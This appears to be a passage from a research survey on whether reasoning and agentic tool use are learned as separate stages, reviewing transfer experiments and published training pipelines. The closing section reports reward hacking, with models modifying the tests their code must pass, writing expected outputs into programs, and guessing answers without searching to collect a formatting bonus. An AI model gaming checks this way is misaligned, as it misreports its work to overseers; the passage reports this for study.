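Poor credit assignment can also look like competition between reasoning and tool use. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model learning to solve mathematics problems with code. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model trained without tools, while a growing share of its code failed to run. The paper traces the decline to three linked causes. First, as with the useful searches above, training penalizes even the calls that worked if the final answer is wrong. When wrong attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones, the total credit for calling tools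 becomes negative, even if most attempts succeed. Second, averaging over tokens can strengthen this effect by giving long wrong attempts extra weight. Third, a model whose code fails tends to try again, and training penalizes the new calls too if the final answer is still wrong.

The remedy has three parts, one of which keeps the average advantage of tool-call tokens from falling below zero. The remedy raised average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.61 points while keeping the weights shared. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) also attributes models' failure to try their tools often enough to credit assignment.

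DART leaves credit assignment unchanged and still beats a single adapter of the same size, so credit assignment can't be the whole problem. Credit assignment and shared weights may both limit performance. But with the 3-billion-parameter instruct model, the credit correction gained 5.7 points over its own Search-R1 baseline, nearly as much as the 6.3 points DART gained over its baseline, and reached a higher score than DART. It therefore isn't clear that shared weights are the main obstacle for these search agents.

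### Separate weights without separate stages

DART uses separate adapters for reasoning and queries, but trains them at the same time, on the same trajectories and reward. The query adapter trains on questions that the reasoning adapter has already processed, and the reasoning adapter's input includes the results of the queries. This supports the view that the abilities are separable in training, at least in that they can occupy different weights. It does not suggest that one must be learned before the other, because the two adapters learn together.

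One of Li and colleagues' comparisons even suggests a benefit from learning together. They took the two trained DART adapters and tested each without the other, leaving the remaining tokens to the frozen model. They then compared these with the hybrids built from specialized models. On HotpotQA, with 3-billion-parameter models, the results were:

| Part with training | From DART | From a specialized model |
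|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35.9% | 32.4% |
| Query writing | 28.3% | 21.2% |

Li and colleagues take this as confirmation that joint training degrades each ability. But each specialized model had learned from only one type of token, while DART's adapters had trained together. A simpler interpretation is that each adapter learned more because the other was also improving. If so, the best arrangement for these tasks is to train separate weights together, which is hard to describe as two stages.

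In the same table, trained reasoning helps more than trained query writing. However, the "reasoning" adapter also controls when the model searches and when it stops, which is closer to agency than the wording of a query is. This weakens the result as support for putting reasoning first, as OpenAI's ladder does.

The nearest evidence at a larger scale comes from the company Abacus.AI. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) further trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in a command line. They trained it to imitate only the action tokens, which they define to include the decision to stop thinking, and added a penalty that kept its reasoning close to the original. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 60.7 to 69.1 percent, and its general abilities stayed about the same. A developer can therefore improve how a large model acts while changing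 its reasoning very little.

Sandha and colleagues' result is good evidence that reasoning and tool use can be trained separately, but their model already reasoned well, so it doesn't show that a model can act as an agent without reasoning. They trained on supervised examples, and the result doesn't show whether joint reinforcement learning would have done worse. *WeAct* (2026) separates the training further, using independently trained adapters for planning, searching and writing on one frozen model.

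No other group seems to have repeated the six-variant measurement, and Li and colleagues did not extend it to their largest model. For that model, which has 14 billion parameters, they compared only final scores, and the lead of 1.7 points was the smallest in their question-answering results. Their agents could take at most four actions per question, all searches or database queries. An agent that spends days editing files and sending messages must choose between thinking and acting many more times, and interference could be much larger or could disappear.

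## Experiments on whether training one ability improves the other

Training on one ability can improve the other, which researchers call transfer. If reasoning is a stage before agency, as in OpenAI's levels, better reasoning should make a better agent, while practice at acting need not improve reasoning. Strong transfer in both directions would suggest that the two abilities belong to a single stage, and weak transfer in both would suggest that they are largely independent.

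Transfer is weaker evidence than the asymmetry test, which shows whether one ability can be strong while the other is weak. Swimming improves people's running, but plenty of good runners can't swim. Similarly, reasoning practice might greatly help agents without being necessary.

### From reasoning to agency

The largest experiment in this direction comes from the Russian technology company Yandex, which released a model with 80 billion parameters in November 2026. Lialikova, Taekina and colleagues (2026), in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, describe how they trained it. After general training on 17.5 trillion tokens and two stages that prepared it for longer texts, the model went through a "reasoning stage" of 280 billion tokens. The team kept a copy from before this stage, gave both copies the same cold start, and compared them on agentic tests:

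| Test | Task | Without the stage | With the stage | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Calling functions | 67.8% | 69.2% | 1.4 |
| DeepPlanning, shopping | Planning | 26.7% | 29.2% | 2.5 |
| DeepPlanning, travel | Planning | 15.8% | 20.8% | 5.0 |
| τ²-bench | Dealing with users and services | 69.1% | 73.8% | 4.7 |
| τ²-bench, pass@4 | Same | 93.1% | 94.9% | 1.8 |
| VitaBench | Dealing with users and services | 15.7% | 23.6% | 7.9 |
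| VitaBench, pass@4 | Same | 36.5% | 52.0% | 15.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 31.0% | 54.2% | 23.2 |

Every score rose, least for calling functions and most for repairing software. This is roughly what we would expect if reasoning matters most in long tasks.

But the stage's name is misleading. The report's abstract calls it a stage for "reasoning and agentic interaction", and its conclusion lists tool-use trajectories among the stage's data, alongside worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The later copy was therefore trained in both abilities, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from reasoning.

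Other figures in the report are suggestive but conflicting. Before the cold start, the reasoning stage raised the share of problems from HMMT, a February 2026 mathematics contest, that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts from 24.3 to 96.9 percent. After the cold start, the copy with the reasoning stage led by only 3.8 points on a single attempt at HMMT and 6.6 points on Codeforces programming problems. Such modest improvements in reasoning seem unlikely to account for the whole 23.2-point gain in software repair, so practice with tools probably explains some of it. But when the team tested software-engineering data separately, it added only 3 points to a software-engineering evaluation. The reasoning stage also included difficult programming problems, which may help with software repair more than mathematics does.

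In early experiments, Lialikova and colleagues also trained a version of their model on difficult reasoning tasks with no tool-use data. They gave it and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen base model the same agentic cold start, and their version did substantially worse on most agentic benchmarks. Adding tool-use trajectories during pretraining narrowed the gap, and the resulting model matched or beat Qwen on some tasks. In later reinforcement learning, a model pretrained with agentic data also learned more stably and reached a higher level than one pretrained without it.

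The team's conclusion that reasoning alone is not enough for agents seems right, although the report gives no scores for these comparisons. It also doesn't compare the version trained on reasoning alone with one that had no reasoning stage, which would isolate the effect of reasoning. Training on reasoning alone might have helped a good deal and still left the model behind Qwen.

A much smaller experiment does isolate the effect of training one ability on the other. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics alone for 100 reinforcement learning updates. They then tested it on two agentic benchmarks it had not been trained on. ALFWorld is a text game in which the player does household chores by typing commands, and WebShop is a simulated store in which the player must buy a product that fits a description.

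| | Before training | After mathematics only |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, tasks completed | 1.34% | 11.64% |
| WebShop, score with partial credit | 8.33 | 21.79 |
| WebShop, tasks completed | 0.93% | 0.47% |

Mathematics problems don't involve shopping or household tasks, so the first two gains are real transfer, but they may have little to do with better reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the untrained model scored 6.97 percent. Guessing would earn 25 percent, so the model was evidently failing to give usable answers. Mathematics training raised the score to 35.45 percent, perhaps partly by teaching the model to follow instructions and finish with an answer in the right form. Those habits would also help in a game. The trained model is still a weak agent, since it completes only 12 percent of its chores.

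### From a household game to science exams

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that corrected Search-R1's credit assignment, studied the other direction in *Agentic Critical Training*. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, then tested the models without further training on GPQA-Diamond and on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

In the proposed method, the model judges actions instead of taking them. For each step of an expert's game, it sees the expert's action and one alternative that the untrained model suggested, in random order. It reasons about the two actions and picks one. The reward is 1 for the expert's action and 0.1 for another action that the game allows, and the model loses 0.5 if it leaves out the required markers. The content of the reasoning does not affect the reward.

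They compared this method with plain imitation of the expert, with imitation followed by reinforcement learning in the game, and with three earlier methods that train a model to imitate written reflections as well as actions.

| Training on ALFWorld | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, answering directly | 32.62% | 78.60% | 42.93% |
| None, reasoning first | 50.00% | 86.93% | 51.52% |
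| Imitation | 85.71% | 87.00% | 44.61% |
| Early Experience (reflections) | 86.43% | 86.86% | 51.85% |
| SAND (reflections) | 85.71% | 81.00% | 52.53% |
| Agent-R (reflections) | 87.86% | 86.53% | 52.86% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 94.28% | 87.07% | 52.36% |
| Choosing between two actions | 62.14% | 87.73% | 53.37% |

Training the model to choose between actions gave the highest average score on both exams. The trained model scored 0.80 points higher than the untrained model on MATH-500 and 1.85 points higher on GPQA-Diamond, or about four more correct answers on each. The untrained model's GPQA-Diamond score had a standard deviation of 1.89 points across three runs, so the gain there could easily be chance.

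The most successful agents were trained by imitation followed by reinforcement learning, which raised their success in the game by 44 points but their exam scores by only 0.14 and 0.84 points. Of the trained versions, the one with the best exam scores did worst at the game. If getting better at acting made a model better at reasoning, one would expect the versions that did better at the game to have better exam scores too.

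It's also debatable whether choosing between two actions counts as agentic training, because the model never sees the result of its choice and the task is more like a multiple-choice exam than doing chores. Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice relied on written reasoning, using 400 pairs of actions that the model hadn't seen. The untrained model picked the expert's action 45.00 percent of the time and the trained one 86.50 percent. When the trained model had to choose without writing any reasoning, it still got 80.75 percent right. Most of what it had learned therefore didn't depend on written reasoning, which may be why so little of it carried over to the exams.

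The clearest effect in the table is that imitation lowered the GPQA-Diamond score by 6.91 points, almost to the level of the untrained model answering directly. The expert's games consist of short commands with hardly any extended thought, and Liu and colleagues suspect that copying them disrupts the model's habit of reasoning. In one example, the imitation-trained model wrote 37,924 characters about a physics question and then guessed wrong, while the version trained to choose between actions answered correctly in 10,669. Reinforcement learning after imitation brought the score back up to 52.36 percent.

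Their experiments also provide some evidence for the first direction. They used the choosing task as a warm-up before imitation and reinforcement learning, and repeated the sequence with a warm-up that asked for a choice without reasoning. The agents whose warm-up included reasoning did better on WebShop (42.80 against 38.47 percent) and on ScienceWorld, a game of simple experiments (34.63 against 28.12 points). On ALFWorld they did better in familiar rooms (96.19 against 94.52 percent) but worse in new ones (91.54 against 92.54 percent).

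### Puzzle games on top of mathematics

Yuan and colleagues tested whether games add anything to mathematics training. They trained two more copies of their 4-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics as before, along with Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper. They rewarded one copy only for winning. They compared each of the other copy's moves with those of a program that can solve the puzzles, giving a reward of 1 for a move the program would make, 0 for any other legal move and −1 for an illegal one. This second copy also wrote four candidate moves at each position and played one of the highest-scoring ones.

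| Test | Untrained | Mathematics | Plus games, reward for winning | Plus games, reward for each move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.70% | 91.38% | 91.89% | 92.47% |
| MATH-500 | 67.20% | 78.88% | 81.20% | 81.36% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.48% | 19.06% | 17.71% | 22.50% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.19% | 19.38% | 17.19% | 19.69% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 6.97% | 35.45% | 38.08% | 38.18% |
| BBH | 14.71% | 43.65% | 54.23% | 58.07% |
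| MMLU-Pro | 17.01% | 57.60% | 58.91% | 56.95% |
| Average | 29.47% | 49.34% | 51.32% | 52.75% |

Training on mathematics raised the average score by 19.87 points. Adding games raised it by another 1.98 points with a reward for winning and 3.41 points with a reward for each move. Without BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks that each model was tested on only once, the gains from games shrink to about 0.5 and 1.6 points.

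Even these small gains may overstate how much acting improves reasoning. These copies trained on the games in addition to the full mathematics training, so they had more practice overall, and more mathematics might have helped as much. Sudoku and Minesweeper are also reasoning puzzles played one move at a time, so a gain from practicing them is weak evidence of what a model would learn from booking flights.

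Training on the games helped more with other agentic tasks. With a reward for each move, the success rate on ALFWorld rose from 11.64 to 16.12 percent and the WebShop score rose from 21.79 to 42.01. With a reward for winning, the ALFWorld success rate was 11.04 percent and the WebShop score was 32.76. Neither copy completed more than 1.33 percent of the WebShop tasks.

### A code tool in other subjects

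In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. They then tested the models on questions from other subjects, using TheoremQA, which requires applying theorems, and WebInstruct, which covers fields from physics to philosophy.

| Model | GPQA | TheoremQA | WebInstruct | Average |
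|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained, no tool | 32.4% | 41.4% | 60.4% | 44.7% |
| 7B, untrained, with Python | 28.5% | 35.2% | 52.3% | 38.7% |
| 7B, trained, with Python | 35.6% | 50.3% | 73.6% | 53.2% |
| 32B, untrained, no tool | 38.6% | 48.2% | 68.5% | 51.8% |
| 32B, untrained, with Python | 35.1% | 42.8% | 61.9% | 46.6% |
| 32B, trained, with Python | 46.4% | 57.4% | 82.3% | 62.0% |

Before training, both models did worse with Python than without it. After training on mathematics alone, they did better in other subjects with Python than they had before training, with or without it. The earlier ToRL and ReTool models show the same pattern in this comparison, averaging 50.9 and 57.9 percent.

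Chen and colleagues conclude that models can carry a skill with a tool from one subject to another, and the scores support that. The scores don't show that practice with a tool improves reasoning, because the trained models always had the tool during the test. The experiment also didn't include a copy of the model trained on the same mathematics without Python. When Ma and colleagues ran that kind of control for the image-cropping tool, practice with the tool made almost no difference to accuracy without it.

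More than tool use may have transferred. Chen and colleagues found improvements in all five subjects they examined separately, including philosophy, where Python programs probably contribute little. Better reasoning could explain this, but so could the habit of ending with a clearly marked answer. Some scores in the paper's text also don't match its tables, so the smaller differences deserve little weight.

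The transfer beyond mathematics depended on rewarding both a correct answer and a properly formatted tool call, as the full method does. Without this two-part reward, the smaller model's WebInstruct score fell from 73.6 to 60.2 percent and the larger model's from 82.3 to 68.9, about where the untrained models stood without a tool. The smaller model still kept much of its improvement in mathematics, scoring 37.5 percent on the 2024 AIME, against 3.2 before training.

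### Reaching a good position and finishing from it

These results leave open why a model can improve so much at a game and so little on an exam. *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, September 2026) may help explain the difference. The study used finished models from two public projects. Each pair had one model trained by imitation and one trained by reinforcement learning. One model started a task, and at a set point either the same model or the other continued from the same history. Testing all four combinations separates skill at reaching a promising position from skill at finishing the task from there.

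In ALFWorld, a second model takes over when the game is exactly two actions from success, which a program confirms by trying the possible continuations. In rooms that were new to the models, the imitation-trained model reached such a position in 13.3 percent of 120 attempts and the reinforcement-trained model in 82.5 percent. Starting from identical copies of both models' positions, 115 in all, the imitation-trained model finished 56.5 percent of the tasks and the reinforcement-trained model 95.7 percent. In familiar rooms, the imitation-trained and reinforcement-trained models reached such a position in 15.8 and 81.7 percent of attempts, and finished 49.6 and 76.1 percent of the tasks from the positions reached, respectively.

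Reinforcement learning had improved both skills, but the larger gain was in reaching a position. When the imitation-trained model failed to get there, it was almost always stuck repeating actions that changed nothing. The model trained with reinforcement learning got there more often with eight actions than the imitation-trained model did with 48. Noticing that an action had no effect and trying another is a large part of agency, but a model that already checks its written work may gain little on exams from learning to do the same in a kitchen. This is a conjecture, since Liu and Qian didn't give their models exams.

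The experiments also used TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips from a database. In this test, the second model takes over just before the first would have made its final response, so the first does most of the research and the second mainly has to turn it into a plan that meets the traveler's requirements. The second model can still use tools, but has at most four turns.

| Test | Imitation starts and finishes | Imitation starts, RL finishes | RL starts, imitation finishes | RL starts and finishes |
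|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner, 1.5B | 6.1% | 14.4% | 7.8% | 33.9% |
| TravelPlanner, 3B | 12.2% | 24.4% | 22.2% | 48.9% |
| TravelPlanner, 7B | 20.0% | 29.4% | 38.9% | 58.9% |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 5.0% | 9.2% | 43.3% | 65.0% |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 5.8% | 12.5% | 48.3% | 79.2% |

(RL stands for the model trained by reinforcement learning.)

For the smallest travel models, the better finisher helped more than the better starter, and for the largest it was the other way around. In every row, having both helped more than the sum of their separate gains. For ALFWorld, this is because the success rate is the chance of reaching a position multiplied by the chance of finishing from it. In new rooms, the reinforcement-trained model gets 0.825 × 0.960, or 79.2 percent. A better finisher can't help in an attempt that never reaches that position, so switching to one added 6.7 points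 after a poor start and 30.8 after a good one.

The same arithmetic might explain Yandex's results. A model that reasons well but has never used tools may rarely reach a point where its reasoning matters, and practice with tools would then make the same reasoning much more useful. If so, how much reasoning improves agency depends on how good an agent the model already is. Testing this would require the version trained on reasoning alone, which Yandex left out of its table.

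### How unequal the two directions are

Agentic training doesn't always transfer even to other agentic tasks. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on customer service for airlines and shops, then tested it on customer service for telephone companies. Reinforcement learning with a reward for the final outcome lowered its success rate on the test from 20.2 to 13.5 percent. When a stronger model judged each action instead, the rate rose slightly, to 22.5 percent.

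Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that results depended on the training method. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model by imitation and another by reinforcement learning, then changed the tools. The reinforcement-trained copy coped better with misleading tool names, new calculation rules and a move from address searches to medical registration. But both copies did badly when two tools had to be used in the opposite order, even though the instructions stated the new order. The untrained model lost 8.5 points on this test, while the imitation-trained copy, which had learned a fixed routine instead of how to plan, lost between 28.0 and 39.9, depending on how long it had trained.

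So far, transfer looks stronger from reasoning to agency than in the other direction. Training on mathematics alone clearly improved ALFWorld scores, while training that raised ALFWorld scores by 44 points left exam scores almost unchanged. This asymmetry is what one would expect from OpenAI's ladder, but the comparison is biased toward it. Qwen3-8B already scored 87 percent on MATH-500 before its ALFWorld training, so it had little room to improve, while the model trained on mathematics started near zero on ALFWorld. The agentic training was also narrow, consisting of one household game or a few puzzles. A fairer test would be to train a model on a wide range of agentic tasks, with as much computation as Yandex spent on its reasoning stage, and then examine it without tools.

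The training method matters more for transfer from agency to reasoning, where it can determine whether reasoning improves slightly or gets worse. Imitating short expert actions lowered Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA-Diamond by about 7 points because the demonstrations contained almost no reasoning, and reinforcement learning restored those points. A laboratory that trained agents by imitation could easily mistake such a loss for a conflict between agency and reasoning.

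## How laboratories order and combine the training

The controlled experiments mostly used small models and a few kinds of task. A company that trains a large model for release has to combine mathematics, programming, search and customer service in one product, and several companies have published how they did it. Their reports show what developers found to work, but are weaker evidence about the alternatives, because a company that spends weeks on a training run seldom repeats it in a different order.

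The published pipelines follow three designs. Mixed pipelines put reasoning problems and agentic tasks into one reinforcement learning stage. Staged pipelines put them in successive stages. In the third design, developers train separate specialist models and then merge them. Some developers have settled on staged pipelines with reasoning first, as one might expect if reasoning is a stage before agency. But DeepSeek, whose R1 had no tools, later tried both of the other designs.

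### DeepSeek-V3.2 and the mixed stage

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, December 2025) describes a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek first trained specialist models in six domains: mathematics, programming, general logical reasoning, general agentic tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. It trained them all from the same base model using large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then used each specialist to generate training examples for its domain and trained the final model to imitate them all, a method known as specialist distillation. DeepSeek found that models trained on these examples scored only slightly below the specialists.

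DeepSeek then trained the final model with thousands of steps of reinforcement learning on reasoning, agentic tasks and human preferences together, which effectively closed the remaining gap. It mixed them because models trained on one kind of task after another often lose what they learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This is joint training in both senses, with shared trajectories and weights.

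The agentic part of the mix had about 85,000 tasks:

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real | Written by models |
| Code | 24,667 | Real | Taken from the internet |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Real | Taken from the internet |
| General | 4,417 | Artificial | Written by models |

In the code tasks, the model repairs real software projects and tests check the result. The interpreter tasks are problems in mathematics, logic and data science that require running Python. For the general tasks, DeepSeek had an agent build 1,827 small artificial environments, each with its own database and tools. One task, which is hard to solve but easy for a program to check, is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, on a meal budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel.

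In about two thirds of the tasks, the model searches for information or calculates with an interpreter, and it changes little outside its own context. Even the trip task is largely a logic puzzle that uses a database. The tasks as a whole are therefore closer to reasoning with tools than to OpenAI's third level, in which a system works independently for days.

DeepSeek also tried training on the general tasks alone, with the model's written reasoning switched off. Scores rose substantially on three tests of tool use, on which an earlier version, whose agentic training covered only search and code, had not improved. Reinforcement learning can make a large model better at using tools without rewarding any written reasoning. But this model had already been trained to imitate specialists in mathematics and logic, so the result doesn't show that a weak reasoner can become a good agent.

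The final model can also work with its reasoning switched off, but how much its performance drops depends on the task. Its score fell from 73.1 to 72.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and from 38.0 to 26.5 percent on MCP-Mark, which tests the use of unfamiliar tools.

DeepSeek trained a variant called V3.2-Speciale with reinforcement learning on reasoning data only. It beat the mixed model on all eight reasoning tests in DeepSeek's comparison, for example by 99.2 to 92.5 percent on the February 2025 HMMT contest. These results do not isolate the effect of mixing, because DeepSeek also relaxed the penalty for long answers and added training data for proofs. With the relaxed penalty, Speciale wrote about 27,000 tokens per HMMT problem, while the mixed model wrote 19,000. The longer answers could account for most of the difference in scores.

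### Joining reasoning and tool use by prompting

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a cold start that the model needed before this reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had examples of long reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, and it used instructions to combine the two.

In its illustration, all three prompts pose the same programming problem, which is to swap every two neighboring items in a list. One prompt instructs the model to reason between special markers and then answer. Another describes a Python tool and the format for calling it, and the example that follows contains tool calls but no reasoning. The third instructs the model to call the tool during its reasoning, which neither kind of example contains. It allows up to 20 calls and instructs the model to stop once it has an answer.

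DeepSeek admits that the results were not robust. The model produced the desired trajectories only occasionally, but often enough for reinforcement learning.

This cold start is more informative about the ladder of capabilities than the mixed stage is. The model learned to reason from one set of examples and to use tools from another, so the two abilities could be trained separately to a useful degree. Neither set depended on the other, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that tool use has to wait for reasoning. A few lines of instructions were enough to get the model to combine the two some of the time, so the step from reasoning to reasoning with tools seems short. But the base model had presumably learned a good deal of both in pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show that either can develop without the other.

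DeepSeek also had to decide how long the model should keep its reasoning. R1 discarded it when the next round of messages arrived. With tools, that would force the model to reason through the whole problem again after every result. V3.2 keeps its reasoning while only tool results come in, so the reasoning also serves as the agent's memory of what it is trying to do. When the user writes again, V3.2 discards the reasoning but keeps the tool calls and their results. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model's note that it still needs the second date would remain available when the search engine returned the first.

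Some agent software triggers the deletion by passing tool results to the model as if the user had typed them, and DeepSeek recommends switching reasoning off in such software. Whether a model's reasoning supports its actions therefore depends partly on how the surrounding software presents tool results.

### DeepSeek-V4 and distillation from specialists

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the next major version, still uses specialists in domains such as mathematics, coding, agentic tasks and instruction following, but replaces the final mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation from more than ten of them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempts itself, so it learns from situations that it gets into, and the specialists supply the probabilities they would have given to each next token. In V3.2's distillation, the specialists wrote the examples, so the student saw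 only situations that a specialist would get into.

Training minimizes this sum:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist number $i$ of $N$, and $w_i$ is the weight DeepSeek gives that specialist. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a single token it is

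$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{E}(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over every token the model could write next. Suppose, to take an invented case, that the student is undecided between calling a tool and carrying on in prose, and gives each a probability of 0.5. The specialist would call the tool with probability 0.9. The divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the specialist's.

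The formula includes every specialist, but DeepSeek explains that the student learns from the one that suits the task, such as the mathematics specialist for mathematics problems.

*LoongSage* (2026), which describes software for this kind of training, calls distillation a denser channel of supervision. The student model gets a target at every token, including the one where it opens the wrong file, instead of one score per attempt. But the credit assignment problem remains, because the specialist models that teach it first had to learn from end-of-task scores.

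DeepSeek says the new method avoids the performance loss that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning or with averaging the weights of several models. This nearly reverses its argument for V3.2, which was that mixing prevents forgetting. DeepSeek does not compare the two methods side by side or name the domains that lost performance. V3.2's mixed stage also included training on human preferences, so the loss could have come from a conflict between mathematics and writing as easily as from one between reasoning and agentic tasks.

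Unlike DART, which keeps its adapters separate, V4 starts with separate specialists but ends with one set of weights that must handle every task. If the final model does nearly as well as the specialists that taught it, then one network can hold all of these abilities, and the difficulty with mixing comes from learning them from rewards at the same time.

### Specialists in agentic tasks also reason

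DeepSeek did not split reasoning and agency between V4's specialist models, so its use of specialists is not in itself evidence for separate stages. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the specialists in all six domains, including the three agentic ones, could work with or without written reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4* adapts the same procedure and trains separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning. When reasoning is on, the model's instructions require it to finish thinking before it calls a tool.

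A specialist in agentic tasks can very probably reason too. The specialists are divided by subject rather than by ability, and reasoning and tool use still develop together in the agentic specialist.

Moonshot, another Chinese company, seems to have moved in the same direction. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a joint reinforcement learning stage in which the model interacts with real and synthetic environments. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on Moonshot's report about the next generation, lists supervised training, nine experts trained by reinforcement learning, and then distillation from several teachers. The experts differ by domain and by effort, so the amount of reasoning is a setting within each domain, not a separate domain. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) also describes experts for separate domains, which the developers combined by merging both models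 and data.

The clearest example of training reasoning and tool use together is Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters that the American company Reflection released in November 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes just two experts, one "agentic" and one for alignment, which Reflection merged by distillation. The agentic expert learned mathematics, science, competitive programming, software engineering, terminal work, web search and general tool use in a single four-week reinforcement learning run. Reflection chose to separate only alignment from the rest of this training.

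The run also included something close to an experiment on training order. From 26 to 52 percent of the way through, the model trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming, and from 52 to 65 percent only on software engineering. Reflection reports that software engineering scores held steady during the reasoning phase, and that science and programming scores did not fall during the software phase.

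Neither phase caused the harm one would expect if reasoning and agency competed strongly for the same weights. But software engineering scores only held their level through a long stretch of pure reasoning practice, which suggests that they gained little from it. If better reasoning were the main thing agents needed, those scores should have risen. The model had already trained on a broader mix, however, so it may have been past the point where mathematics helps.

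Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 50.1 percent early in the run to 57.9 percent when the run was 83 percent complete, before Reflection had added any search or browsing tasks to the reinforcement learning. This is good evidence of transfer, but it doesn't show which training produced it, because the period covers the reasoning phase, the software phase and some broader training afterwards. The model had also seen examples from every domain, including search, in its short supervised phase.

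### Pipelines that train reasoning first

Other developers do put reasoning first. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a model from the shopping company Shopee. Its reinforcement learning began with code, mathematics and instruction following. Once that training had stabilized, Shopee added e-commerce, tool use and general questions. It kept the medium and hard problems from the earlier phase so that the model would not lose the earlier skills. The later phase therefore trained reasoning and tool use together.

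The most detailed account of a staged pipeline is Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from a public base model with 106 billion parameters and trained it in eight stages, each continuing from the model the previous stage produced. They began with supervised training, then used reinforcement learning, first on reasoning, competitive programming and instruction following, then on general agentic tasks, agentic coding and search, and finally on human preferences.

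The general-agent stage used about 2,000 tasks in artificial environments. In one of them, the model has to make a playlist of an artist's most popular songs with the tools of a music service, and a program then checks the service's database. Chang and colleagues measured two agentic tests and four others before and after the stage:

| Test | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (many tools) | 34.95% | 42.75% | +7.80 |
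| Tau2-Retail (customer service) | 74.00% | 83.80% | +9.80 |
| AIME 2026 | 87.08% | 87.60% | +0.52 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 94.73% | 96.16% | +1.43 |
| GPQA | 73.36% | 76.39% | +3.03 |
| LiveCodeBench | 71.21% | 73.36% | +2.15 |

Training the model to act did no visible harm to its reasoning here. Its GPQA score rose by about three points, more than half of the 5.32 points that the reasoning stage had added. This gain is weak evidence that training a model to act improves its reasoning, because measurements of the same model can differ by nearly as much. Chang and colleagues give the model's GPQA score before this training as 73.36 percent in one place and 71.1 percent elsewhere in their report.

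The model handled 74 percent of the customer-service tasks before any agentic reinforcement learning, because its supervised training included many agent examples. General-agent and coding-agent examples made up 46 percent of the supervised data, or 34 percent of the tokens the model learned from, and many of them alternated between reasoning and tool calls. Chang and colleagues insist that this stage built broad abilities and was not just a warm-up. The model was therefore first trained on reasoning and tool use together, and Rufus-Air's order of stages applies only to reinforcement learning.

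They did compare two orders for one step, instruction-following training, which produced larger gains when the model had already been through the reasoning stage, especially on the most complex instructions. They call reasoning a prerequisite for that skill, which is the kind of dependence the ladder requires. They did not compare orders for agency. They say that their order worked, but that they had not shown it to be the best. They also did not try training specialist models and merging them.

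*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu, warns that optimizing for different objectives in sequence can steadily erode a model's earlier abilities. Zhipu therefore ends its staged pipeline with distillation from the model's own earlier checkpoints, so that the model relearns what it has lost. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) raises a similar concern about training a model directly on agentic tasks, and tests whether distillation from a model with agentic training better preserves general abilities.

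### Reasons for an order that have little to do with the abilities

Chang and colleagues give two reasons for the order of their training stages. The first is that the stages go from basic to advanced abilities, which sounds like the ladder. The second, which they treat as the main principle, is that rewards that are hard to cheat should come first. Models often find ways to earn a reward without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking, and the longer a model trains on a flawed reward, the more it exploits the flaws.

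Reasoning problems have such rewards, since a model can't do much to a mathematics problem except answer it. An agent can also tamper with its surroundings. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the examples of a model modifying the tests its code is supposed to pass, or writing the expected outputs into the program. Reflection used another model to inspect the successful attempts, and cut the reward for any that involved cheating. An early version of the reward in Rufus-Air's search stage included a bonus for correctly formatted answers, and the model learned to collect it by guessing without searching.

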